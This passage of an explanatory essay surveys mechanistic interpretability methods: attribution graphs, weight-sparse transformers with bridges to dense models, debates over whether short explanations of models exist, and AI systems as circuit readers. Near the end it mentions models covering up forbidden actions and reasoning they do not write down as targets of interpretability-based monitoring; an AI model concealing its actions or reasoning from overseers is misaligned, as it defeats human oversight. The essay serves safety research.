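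The graphs can also reveal steps that nobody was looking for. The model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. A search for the smallest circuit is less likely to turn up a mechanism like this, because it starts with a task and examples of right answers.

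Predictions from the graphs are often roughly right but wrong in detail. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. A reader could learn from this graph that the model handles last digits separately, but couldn't predict exactly how it will answer when the features for one of them are suppressed.

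### What the stand-in costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the method's developers, and their published examples come from the successes. They write that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

When the method works, an experienced reader can spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their much smaller circuits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the day included testing the descriptions, while the one or two hours leave out any further validation and the considerable effort of training the substitute. Still, the difference suggests that reading time depends on more than the number of edges. Lindsey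 and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display for tracing paths and looking up features.

The error terms are a more serious drawback. They have no description, and no edges lead into them, so a path traced back to one stops there. But they show how much of the computation is missing, which a pruned circuit with a high score may not do.

Gao and colleagues also object that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect which features researchers chose to learn. Interventions in the original model can answer part of this objection. If activating California features makes the model answer Sacramento, those features must correspond to something real in the model. But the experiments usually test the main boxes in a diagram, not the thousands of edges behind them.

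Finally, an attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build a more general graph from virtual weights, which are the fixed direct connections between features, but interference made many of the largest ones hard to interpret. They got clearer results by taking into account how often two features are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, the adjusted weight is

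$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Two features that are never active together get an adjusted weight of zero, however large $V_{ij}$ is. The adjustment removes interference, but it also makes some connections with extremely small virtual weights look strong, and it handles inhibition badly. The general graph would therefore reflect both what the weights allow and what the sample of text happened to contain.

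### The price of getting both

Training with most weights at zero comes closest to giving small circuits and clear units without a substitute. According to Gao and colleagues, the resulting model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model cost \$1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost \$100 million to \$1 billion.

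Some of this may be avoidable, because many neurons in the sparse models stop being active during training and better methods could put them back to use. But computer chips multiply dense matrices much more efficiently than matrices with zeros scattered through them. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

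"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests training a series of sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that also occur in dense models. One encouraging example is that sparse and dense models both fail on long nested lists, although this doesn't establish that dense models use the same algorithm.

Another option is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to a dense model that was already trained. Each bridge is a pair of maps that convert activations between the two models, and there is one before each attention and MLP block. During training, a forward pass could start in one model and finish in the other, and its predictions had to match the dense model's.

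They then changed one node in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change made it more likely to put a colon after `return True`, as if the line were `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

With bridges, the sparse model is again a stand-in for the dense one. Explaining it may not fully explain the dense model, because the two can have matching activations at each block without sharing all of the computation in between. Bridges could still save money. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as refusals or deception, which would explain less of the dense model but might be affordable.

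### Whether a short description exists

All of these methods depend on there being something understandable to find. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) doubts that there is in large models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a description that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is over a billion times smaller. The essay argues that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

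This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of an entire language model, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular mechanisms. In the invented graph of 400 cities and their countries, one sentence describes every edge, but nobody could use it to answer a question about Lyon. The sentence explains how the network uses its facts but doesn't contain those facts, so a short explanation doesn't imply that the network could be smaller. In ARC's case, too, a simple idea about leave-one-out maxima led to a better network, but one with more neurons.

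AI Frontiers also warns that a compressed explanation leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the dangerous ones. The evidence is mixed. The short account of bracket counting predicted unusual failures, but the Clock account of addition can't predict GPT-J's mistakes. A short explanation seems most likely to miss rare cases when it describes an ideal method and omits how the model departs from it.

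The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than individual molecules. This could be enough to detect or change a behaviour, but it might not show which steps produced it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an opposing assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, offer no arguments that it is true, and leave open how to define the class of systems it covers.

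The weak principle would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which no person could grasp, even with effort and a good translation. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people learn new ones all the time. This makes the principle hard to refute. When researchers can't describe a node, the concept may be alien, or they may have chosen the wrong node or not tried for long enough.

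Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect some structure. A network that works on new inputs must have learned regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description. But they add that a shorter description needn't be easier to understand. A zipped text file, for example, is usually shorter than the original but unreadable in a text editor.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns short explanations and the other allows a reader plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. Every part of a large model could be understandable, and there could still be too many parts for anyone to read. For a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai counted about 286,000 neurons. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than two years of full-time work.

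Gao and colleagues consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. This fits the experience of Lindsey and colleagues, whose most consistent finding was complexity. They write that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the mechanisms faithfully. Existing results can't settle whether complex tasks have simple descriptions, since most successes involve behaviours that researchers chose because they looked simple, and a failure could be due to the tools.

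### AI systems as readers

If the main obstacle is reading time, an AI system could remove much of it. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour may be too large for people to understand without automated help. Cammarata describes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people couldn't manage, and Goodfire's later study relied on agents to describe the neurons it examined.

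Small size matters less when the reader is an AI system. A person can keep about a dozen edges in mind, but an AI system can look up 100,000 as needed. Clear units and faithful connections still matter, because an AI can also misread a node whose meaning changes under pruning. With a capable AI reader, it will often make sense to keep the 150-part circuit for "The princess lost" instead of the six-part one, since the extra parts take little effort to read and leaving them out made the explanation misleading.

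The human reader still needs a short explanation. An AI may summarize a large graph in a paragraph, but that summary can mislead, as some of ADAG's labels did. Someone who sees only the summary has to test it on new inputs or trust the system that wrote it.

It is also harder to tell whether an AI reader understands a circuit or is only calculating its output. Like the clerk with the twelve-node circuit, the AI could work through every edge and get the right output without finding any general rule. A fair test could follow the one suggested for programmers reading the bracket circuit, but it would have to stop the AI from running the model or simulating it step by step.

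ARC goes further and doesn't require that a person be able to understand the explanation. It wants an algorithm that uses a network's structure to estimate quantities such as accuracy or the probability of a rare output. Such an explanation could be far too large for anyone to read and still succeed, provided that the estimate is accurate and takes little enough computation. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this.

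### Matching the graph to the purpose

Two large research teams have moved away from trying to explain entire models. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions at other levels of abstraction.

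Lindsey attributes the shift to the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to monitor reasoning that they don't write down. Both needs are urgent. They don't show that full explanations are impossible, but they do change what makes a graph useful. An investigator who wants to know why a model covered up a forbidden action needs to find the steps that led to the cover-up quickly, and can ignore most of the network. According to an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, existing tools are imperfect but can already answer many important questions of this kind.

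Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what its reader wants to do. The table applies this to the graphs described so far.

| Purpose | Suitable graph | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place to change one narrow behaviour | A small pruned circuit, even if some nodes are unclear | Whether the change works in the full model and leaves other behaviour alone |
| Find out how a model reached one surprising answer | An attribution graph with clear features and visible error terms | Whether changing the main steps in the original model changes the answer as expected |
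| Predict where a model will fail on a simple task | A small circuit with clear units, from a sparse model if necessary | Whether the original model fails on the predicted inputs |
| Study a behaviour that depends on many facts or rules | A large graph with clear, well-organised units, perhaps with an AI reader | Whether the summary predicts answers better than examples alone |
| Show that a model will not do something dangerous | None of these by itself | How much of the computation the explanation leaves out |

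The last purpose is the most demanding, because a graph can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part of the model it omits. An attribution graph omits less than a pruned circuit, which leaves out nearly everything by design, but Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a significant chance their method would miss the computation that matters. If it found no problem, they would count that as only very modest evidence that a model is safe.
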